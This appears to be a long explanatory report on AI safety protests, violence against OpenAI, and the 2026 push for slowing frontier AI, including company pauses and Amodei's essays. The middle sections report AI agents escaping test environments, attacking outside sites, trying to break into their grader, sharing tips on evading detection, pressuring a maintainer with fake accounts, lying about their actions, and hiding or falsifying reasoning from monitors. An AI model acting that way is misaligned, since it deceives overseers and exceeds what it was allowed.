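On November 21, 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a reported threat from someone linked to Stop AI. The group said in a statement that day that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and had assaulted another member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. The San Francisco police had warned that Kirchner, the group's co-founder, might be violent, and he disappeared. No attack on OpenAI followed. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial began, and she asked him at the press conference to get in touch.

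PauseAI's American branch also condemned violence, and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. Kirchner had co-organised a protest with PauseAI in 2024, so the two groups' origins were more closely linked than one would expect from their rules.

The attack on Altman's home was more serious. At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house and set fire to an exterior gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he was carrying kerosene and a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

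State prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder and with attempted arson, and federal prosecutors brought explosives and firearm charges. His lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. In July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), so no court had yet tested the evidence. If the document is his, fear of extinction was at least part of his motive, which is compatible with his lawyer's account.

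Barr (2026) also reported in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* that gunfire struck the house a few days later. That incident should not count as AI activism without evidence of a motive.

The suspect had joined PauseAI's online forum about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. It argued that people with legitimate fears need peaceful ways to act on them, or more of them will act alone, according to The Decoder (2026). That is plausible, but this man had such an outlet for about two years and, if the charges are true, attacked anyway. One case cannot show whether these outlets make violence less likely overall.

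The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack. Safety groups already had reason to be careful about their own language. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement and soon parted ways with him, after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks.

The attack gave the movement's opponents an obvious argument against it. Fortune (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in a headline, and the federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism. Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The request was reasonable from someone whose home had just been attacked. OpenAI would also benefit from milder criticism, and The New Yorker had published a long investigation of Altman days earlier.

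There is little evidence that the attack did political damage. In July, three months later, Illinois enacted its safety law and members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. A worse attack, or one by a protest group's own organiser, might have had a different effect.

### Evidence on whether protest works

No decision by a frontier AI company can be traced to a march, a blockade or a hunger strike. The closest case is Google, which reported on safety more promptly after Gemini 2.5 Pro, but PauseAI's protest was only one of several pressures on the company. Protesters may have had more influence on politicians and the public, where it is harder to detect.

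Social Change Lab argued in a 2025 report that social movements "may be particularly well-suited to respond" to AI because it develops quickly and unpredictably. It described existing advocacy as slow, driven by experts and "disconnected from broader public energy", in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* These judgements are about what a movement could do and don't measure the effect of any AI protest.

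There is little direct evidence of how people react to AI protests. In experiments by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, people became more supportive of a pause after seeing media coverage of extinction risk. This effect helps protesters only if reporters write about the risk, and a story about a hunger strike may focus mostly on the striker.

Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, uses Insulate Britain to explain the radical flank effect. In 2021 the group's members sat on major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group later declared that it had failed. But according to Social Change Lab's research, the blockades made home insulation a much more prominent issue. More moderate groups working on insulation then got a better hearing, and policy changed. Gas prices also rose sharply in those years, which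 would have made insulation more attractive anyway.

Protest can also harm the wider movement. Rogers warned that violence can make a whole movement feel "tarnished". The writer Anton Leicht thinks that even peaceful mass protest "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Insulate Britain's blockades helped moderates who had already prepared a specific policy that officials could adopt without much embarrassment. The bills on audits and incident reporting might be that kind of policy for AI, but nobody has shown that Stop AI's blockades won them any votes.

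Campaigns against other technologies provide a longer record. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated how much protest had changed the probability of various restrictions. The estimates were 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's moratorium on new genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s, 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out, and 30 to 60 for the cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops but only a few hours on each of the other cases, and surveyed six expert historians. Harrison had also taken part in AI protests. Because Harrison chose cases in which protest might have mattered, the study cannot show how often protest fails.

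GM crops are a useful comparison because, as with AI in 2023, powerful companies were selling a new technology that had not yet caused an obvious disaster. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Activists got a lot of coverage from small stunts, such as dressing as superheroes to occupy the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto. Mad cow disease, an unrelated food scare, had made people distrust official assurances. The campaigners also had allies in several governments, especially in Green parties.

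Harrison concluded that protesters do better when they present a danger as an injustice. In the geoengineering case, newspapers described Indigenous Saami people standing up to a rich American university. "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", another sign at the October rally, fits that advice better than warnings about superintelligence do. Harrison also stressed "warning shots", events that make a danger visible. The attack on Hugging Face might have been one, yet only two dozen people turned up at OpenAI a few months later.

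The main objection to the comparison is that AI has much richer defenders than GM food had. Worldwide sales of GM seed were about $2.3 billion in 1999. In 2023 the biotechnology industry had arguably still lobbied harder than AI companies, but since then AI investors and executives have started a political network with $100 million, and one AI company has held the largest share sale in history. Governments also see AI as a source of military power, which they never saw in GM crops. GM food offered shoppers very little, whereas a billion people use ChatGPT every month.

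European campaigners against GM food could also target supermarkets instead of having to persuade Monsanto. Supermarkets stood between Monsanto and the public and could drop GM ingredients while losing almost nothing. The large British chains and others did so in 1998 and 1999. AI protesters lack a similar target because AI companies sell directly to hundreds of millions of people and to businesses that want the product.

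## Calls for a slowdown from inside the companies, July to December 2026

AI companies mostly ignored the protesters outside their offices, but in the second half of 2026 some senior people at the companies began asking for slower development. Over the summer, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and attacked outside organisations.

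### The summer's incidents

In July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Amodei later described a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The agents also tried to break into the "grader", the program that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

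Researchers then found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on evading restrictions and detection, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute later said that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

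Both companies stopped some of their training. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August. According to SmarterX, it cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the company was partly following its existing policy.

Anthropic revealed at the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). It used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems where it runs agents. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

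These pauses were partial and short. On August 28 OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

By late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, but they did not mention rogue agents.

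The signers were unusually senior and included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and several of Anthropic's co-founders. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest in 2024, signed alongside Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned in 2023 in support of Sam Altman. The number of signers later passed 1,300.

The employees in 2026 asked only for the means to slow down later, such as a reliable way to check that a rival had slowed down too, whereas the 2023 pause letter had asked companies to stop training large models immediately. Even someone who thought a slowdown would never be necessary could want that option. The signers said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that no tools existed for slowing down together.

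This made the statement easy to sign. The Google staff who opposed Project Maven had demanded that their employer give up a contract, but the 2026 signers asked nothing of theirs. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He also valued the statement for establishing "common knowledge", which at least one promoter of the 2023 letter had hoped that letter would do. The new statement was better suited to this because its signers were building the models, so after July a researcher worried about the pace of development knew that the company's chief scientist might well be worried too.

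### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 7, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in a long post on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a large body of data, so he had helped build the systems he was warning about. Most of the people who left OpenAI in protest in 2024 had worked on safety or policy.

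He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Critics had previously aimed most such accusations at OpenAI.

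Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic then agreed with much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour.

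Hubinger's number was not extreme for the field. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. But such an estimate is much more awkward for a company when the person responsible for aligning its models gives it in public, in support of someone who has just quit. In 2024, people who left OpenAI had risked losing their equity by criticising the company at all.

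The post caused what Nolan called a media storm around Anthropic. A week later, Goertzel (2026) wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that extinction risk had suddenly become "the topic of the hour".

### Amodei's plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, five days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the start of the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that agents as badly aligned as the ones involved, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of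 billions of dollars in damage. This was his own judgement, and he gave no calculation to support it.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists with much the same access as employees. They would check that the company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with measures in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

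Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which would let outsiders verify a slowdown. Amodei called some of the coordination in the second step "legally challenging", presumably because competitors who agree to limit what they build may violate antitrust law. The third step depends on China. He was therefore asking for a slowdown that Anthropic could not carry out alone.

Anthropic still made a real concession on evaluators. They would stay permanently, have the same access as the company's own risk assessors, and be able to publish their findings without its editorial control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators had started work by the end of November.

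Amodei compared the evaluators at Anthropic to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can embarrass the company but cannot fine it or stop a training run. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, and that February it had dropped its promise to pause. But an evaluator who can publish freely would at least make it harder to end the arrangement quietly.

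### Support, hostility and a bill to ban superintelligence

Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the September essay, and Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously, by Goertzel's account. Altman also promoted a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, calling it the most important thing the company had published in a while. The agreement between OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders was notable because they had spent the year fighting over Pentagon contracts and elections, but it committed neither company to slow down before the other.

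Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the essay. Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, considered Amodei's proposed slowdown self-deception and bound to fail. Karpf thought the warning about commercial competition was right but that Amodei was the wrong person to act on it. He noted that Amodei was "very concerned" but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (initial public offering of shares). Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compared the proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice was to stop.

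The Trump White House pushed back against the essay. On September 22, Trump told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence". But the administration later moved some way towards Amodei's plan. It arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and in its Accord on Super Intelligence it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry, according to Amodei.

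On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

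The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first part is hard to apply because models already surpass people at many mental tasks but not others. The second part describes the danger better, but a regulator would have to judge whether a model had such abilities before the model used them.

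Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, which improves its prospects of a hearing. But Trump could veto it, and many Democrats prefer milder rules. Sanders conceded that avoiding the most dangerous forms of AI would ultimately require an agreement with China, and compared it to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

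### OpenAI shelves a model

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become less honest about what it had or had not done, and more likely to act without asking users for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

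Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether it released a model or kept it internal (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In May 2024 the company had compressed GPT-4o's tests into a week to meet a launch date, so giving up a launch suggests that test results now had more influence on its decisions.

The decision also made some commercial sense. Businesses do not want to hand their systems to an agent that exceeds its instructions and then lies about it, especially after a summer of news about rogue agents. OpenAI also gave up a product without slowing its research. It said it would focus on making later models safer and expected them to be even more capable. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

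### Fears about unreleased models

On November 24, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought the unreleased models could be released safely. Anthropic had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The sources also said that such models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

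Some of the concern was technical. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such cheating. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

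Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would prevent the public from misusing them, but it would do little about the danger described in the July statement, because the models could still speed up AI research inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

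The anonymous sources had chosen to speak to a reporter, so they may have been more worried than the average employee. Several also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were and might put profits first. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that concern rose with seniority, unless senior people can be very worried and still continue the work, which is roughly what Coxon had accused Anthropic of doing.

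### Amodei's second essay

Six days later, on November 30, Amodei published a sequel in which he proposed a plan for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, Anthropic would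 wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable.

Amodei wanted a longer version of the 14-day wait to become law for all frontier companies. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. He also wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and thought the government should be able to block a model's release or even its training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. States would mostly remain free to pass stricter laws. His proposal went well beyond SB 53, and in some ways beyond SB 1047, which Anthropic had asked Scott Wiener to weaken in 2024.

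Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, now thought his fog metaphor had been too generous, and that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that federal law should not override stricter state laws on frontier AI. But he objected to the strategy behind the essay, Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays at the front of the field and others copy its good practices. He argued that a company at the front also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, and that the practices it sets are still "woefully inadequate".

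### Why a six-week delay may gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. Its estimates are medians from a model of how AI progress might accelerate, and Lifland stresses that the estimates for the waiting periods are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
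| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

The training delay gains so little because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better training methods and running smaller experiments. When the big run starts in January, it can use whatever they have found since November. Most of the progress from those six weeks therefore still happens, and the company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research.

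That loss can be small. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the new model would make research 5 percent faster than the model Anthropic already uses. Going without it for 42 days would then set research back by about two days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same delay would set it back by about three weeks. Such delays would therefore matter more as AI takes over more of the research.

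Waiting periods work better because the company has to wait before using each new model to help build the next one, so the lost time accumulates. This is probably why the estimated delay is longer for the more distant milestone. The estimated delays are still shorter than the sum of the waits, since the company can continue research with its older models in the meantime.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the AI Futures Project can both be right, because a product released six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even if the company's research has fallen only two days behind.

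The estimate also measures only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. Even if the delay doesn't postpone them much, it will have reduced the risk if the weeks of security work keep a hostile government from stealing the model, or if better alignment keeps its agents from attacking anyone. The AI Futures Project welcomed the waiting periods but thought it would be best to pause AI research itself as soon as possible, which would gain much more time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating an agreement.

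### What moved the companies

The incidents clearly explain the August pauses. OpenAI named the Hugging Face attack as a reason for its pause, and Anthropic spent its pause on monitoring and sandboxes, the safeguards that such incidents had shown to be weak. The incidents explain the later steps less well. Amodei cited the attack in September, but he also wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay, and Anthropic had been arguing for an option to slow development since June, before either company reported its incidents. The accelerating automation of AI research, the other reason Amodei gave, fits that timing better.

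The effect of staff pressure is harder to separate from what the executives already wanted. Nolan reported that the companies' summer pauses were partly a response to employees' concerns. But Amodei had signed the July statement himself, so treating the statement as pressure on him is odd. Coxon's resignation may have affected when the September essay appeared, but it probably did not produce the plan, since a company would struggle to work out permanent access for outside evaluators in five days, and METR had been testing the idea since March.

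Employees probably had more influence through recruitment. Amodei wrote that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic has a strong reason to avoid looking reckless to researchers. Hubinger and Marks had just told potential recruits that its safety methods were inadequate.

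It is fairly certain that the November street protests did not cause the training delay. Anthropic's spokesperson had already told Axios about the delay by November 24, one day after Elliot Callender began his hunger strike and five days after the blockade on the company's first day of trading. The Axios report also came too late to have caused it. Politicians are a more plausible outside influence on the second essay. Amodei published his outline for federal legislation weeks before a Democratic Congress was due to take office, a good time to influence a law that Anthropic would have to obey.

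Commercial interest could also explain some of this, since a reputation for care may reassure customers and investors. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share sale in June, according to The Next Web's timeline of the company's warnings and reversals. The shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day the delay was announced (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*), but one morning's price in a volatile month is very weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

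But a company that wanted only the reputation could have published the essays without postponing its next model or holding back releases. Self-interest better explains why Amodei committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait by itself while asking for a law that would impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. A company sincerely worried about a race would do the same, though, because a long wait that only Anthropic observed might let OpenAI overtake it. Anthropic's next training run is due to begin in January, and Amodei has said the company will postpone it again if necessary.

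## How advice on cooperating with or opposing the companies changed, 2022 to 2026

Many of the people who protested outside Anthropic in November 2026 liked and respected its staff. The AI safety movement and the AI companies had developed together, and since at least 2022 safety advocates had been arguing about whether to stay on friendly terms with the companies.

### The case for staying friendly

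In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander compared AI to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and Greenpeace went to the same parties. Two of the biggest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people worried about safety had helped to found both companies and Anthropic.

Alexander still thought the case for turning against the companies was weak. A campaign of shame would most hurt the companies most capable of feeling shame, which he took to be those three. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to firms that cared less, such as Facebook, and then perhaps to China. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he conceded that a 30-year delay might change the answer because it would give alignment research much more time.

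He also listed what advocates stood to lose. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. The safety field needed to recruit AI researchers, who mostly liked AI research and might come to see advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Some companies were willing to discuss stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results.

Google's experience later gave some support to the argument about shame. The company withheld a chatbot partly because it feared bad publicity, and OpenAI then released ChatGPT. The fear about recruits looks exaggerated, since many company employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI even after three years of letters, lawsuits and protests. Jobs inside the companies also brought less influence than Alexander hoped, at least for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which could not get the computing power it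 needed.

### Critch's defence of OpenAI

Andrew Critch made a different case for restraint in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). Critch had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and at a Berkeley centre for AI safety. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20 percent, and he had signed the pause letter that spring. But he thought critics of OpenAI were "shooting the messenger". The company was easy to attack because it released products, testified to Congress and published its plans. He argued that if critics punished it for this openness, other companies would disclose less and the public would understand the danger later.

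He was much harsher on Microsoft, which he wanted regulators to ban from training large models. One reader replied that Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had chosen it as a partner.

Another reader thought the dispute depended on what limits AI progress. If the price of computing power alone determined when AGI would arrive, OpenAI had helped by letting people see and study intermediate systems earlier without changing the final date. If progress depended on new ideas, OpenAI had brought the date forward by showing that larger language models worked. This reader leaned towards the second view and guessed, without much confidence, that OpenAI had brought AGI forward by three to seven years. The lower end seems more plausible, because Google had built its own chatbot by January 2020.

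Critch also regretted that advocates had been rude to Yann LeCun between about 2015 and 2020, and blamed them for the declining quality of LeCun's arguments about AI risk. That was a personal recollection, and nobody can know what LeCun would have thought if advocates had been kinder.

Critch trusted OpenAI partly because of its Charter, which he expected would lead staff to pressure the company. Six months later, the staff used their power to get Sam Altman reinstated.

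### "Gentle pushback" after November 2023

The board's defeat changed the tone of the advice. Soon afterwards, someone whose job was to be a friendly face of AI safety wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that advocates had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade ingratiating themselves with OpenAI, wrongly believing that board seats would give them influence.

The author compared relations with companies to a game played over many rounds, in which a player who never retaliates invites exploitation. Altman, Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had all got their way by making threats. The post therefore proposed measured pressure: writing an open letter about Altman's conduct, having it professionally investigated, encouraging officials to scrutinise OpenAI and Microsoft, and having awkward conversations with friends who had signed the staff letter. Otherwise, the author wanted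 to stay friendly with the companies.

A reader answered that Altman was a very experienced politician who had just outplayed two senior effective altruists, and that advocates should pick easier fights. The same reader doubted that some of these ideas counted as "gentle pushback". Another replied that the directors had lost inside OpenAI, where Microsoft and the employees had money or careers at stake, and that ambitious politicians had quite different incentives.

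Later events mostly support that last reply. In 2025 campaigners used an open letter and an archive of evidence against OpenAI's restructuring, much as the post had suggested, and two attorneys general obtained real concessions. Politicians were unreliable allies, though, as Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 showed. The post's diagnosis is also doubtful, since the directors lost mainly because they were unprepared, not because they were too friendly to Altman.

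### Ngo's account of backlash

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought advocates had a deeper problem. He made three claims in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a personal 2024 post that OpenAI had not reviewed.

Ngo began by calling the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raised a lot of money, sought influence in governments and companies, favoured people worried about AI for jobs and grants, recruited students and tried to keep some research secret. Every movement does some of this, but Ngo thought this one did more because its members judged actions by their consequences, felt unusual urgency and focused on elites.

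His next claim was that the world defends itself against people who seek power, even when their arguments are good. Since outsiders cannot easily check motives, they look at who would gain. He listed several kinds of backlash:

- public criticism of labs for withholding models
- criticism of centralised funding, such as billionaires' philanthropy
- journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy
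- AI ethics researchers asking whose values the systems would follow
- an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI

Finally, he expected the struggles to get harder. As more people realised that control of AI was worth having, advocates would face opponents who were extremely good at winning power.

Ngo advised advocates to do more work that outsiders would see as legitimate, such as informing the public or designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also thought decision-makers' competence was becoming more important than whether they were already worried about AI. He warned above all against feeling responsible for making everything go well, because people who feel that way try to control others, provoke resistance, become more worried and then seek still more control.

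The prediction about stronger opponents came true within about a year, when AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future. The account of backlash fits some opponents better than others. It explains why the digital rights group EFF, which had nothing to sell, was suspicious of OpenAI's secrecy over GPT-2. But Andreessen Horowitz had start-ups to protect and would probably have fought SB 1047 whoever sponsored it. Ngo's advice that advocates should try less hard to control others also suited his employer, although he noted that AI companies seek power too and that the public already distrusts them for it.

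A later reviewer gave the post a score of zero, accepting Ngo's facts but arguing that he had greatly underestimated how hard it was to avoid polarisation. The reviewer argued that Americans have sorted themselves into two parties that disagree about almost everything, so any prominent issue will tend to become partisan unless the electoral system changes. Advocates therefore have to accept more polarisation in return for more attention, however modestly they behave. By late 2026 AI was very prominent but had not divided cleanly along party lines. Members of both parties had sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and both AI political networks backed candidates from both parties. That could still change, but it suggests that polarisation is slower or less certain than the reviewer expected.

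### Asking company researchers to speak out

In *Safety researchers should take public stance* (2025), Samuel Buteau and Mateusz Bagiński addressed people who had joined AI companies to make them safer but privately thought the race unacceptable. They asked them to say openly that they would prefer a ban on AGI. These researchers could stay in their jobs, as long as everyone knew that they considered this a second-best plan.

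They used a game theory problem called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so each goes after rabbits unless confident that the others want the stag. They compared an international halt to the stag, and argued that researchers who keep quiet make it look as though nobody wants one. They also warned that a job can gradually change a person, so that someone who joins a company to steer it may end up staying only because a replacement might be worse. They wanted the wider community to praise insiders who spoke out and to doubt the motives of those who did not. One reader called this an attempted threat.

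The replies showed that opinions inside the companies varied. Someone working on capabilities at Anthropic wrote that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, and that saying so at work brought little social penalty. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause but wanted colleagues to feel free to call for one.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind declined to take part. He thought a ban was politically hopeless and that campaigning for one would reduce his influence over decisions he could affect. He also said that large companies generally let staff talk to journalists only if they trust them not to cause hostile headlines, and that communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts. He guessed that staff who broke these rules would stop getting permission to speak, and could be fired if they carried on without it. He admitted that people who took his own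 interviews as his full opinion might draw some wrong conclusions.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found this alarming. He argued that companies use alignment research to justify continuing the race, so a researcher who is not free to call it insane lends them respectability. Several elected officials had told him they noticed that the labs were not asking anyone to stop them. He thought even 12 respected people speaking up at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees spoke up in that way.

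The July 2026 statement had far more signatures than that, but its signers asked for the means to slow down later, so Nanda may still be right about the stronger message. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks spoke bluntly that September while staying at Anthropic, but only after Jacob Coxon resigned. That fits Soares's prediction that a researcher who left and said why could make it easier for others to speak.

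Outside readers can't easily judge a company's review of a post. When Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character, he wrote about the ethics of the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He disclosed that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, and said he was speaking only for himself.

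### Whether to call the companies enemies

In *How to think about enemies*, Gabriel Alfour argued that nice, clever people lose political fights because they refuse to admit they have enemies. He defined an enemy as a group, not necessarily evil, whose interests contradict one's own in a lasting way, with no prospect of an early compromise. He used Greenpeace as an example, assuming that his readers favoured nuclear power and carbon markets. In 2019 Greenpeace USA and more than 600 other organisations had told the US Congress that they would "vigorously oppose" such measures. Alfour wanted readers to obey the law and their own morals, stay civil, and negotiate where interests overlapped. He thought enemies were more willing to negotiate with people who had some power.

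Some readers objected that he had not bothered to find out why Greenpeace opposed market schemes. One said it took five minutes to find the argument that a rich country might pay a poor country's dictator to ruin the poor country's environment.

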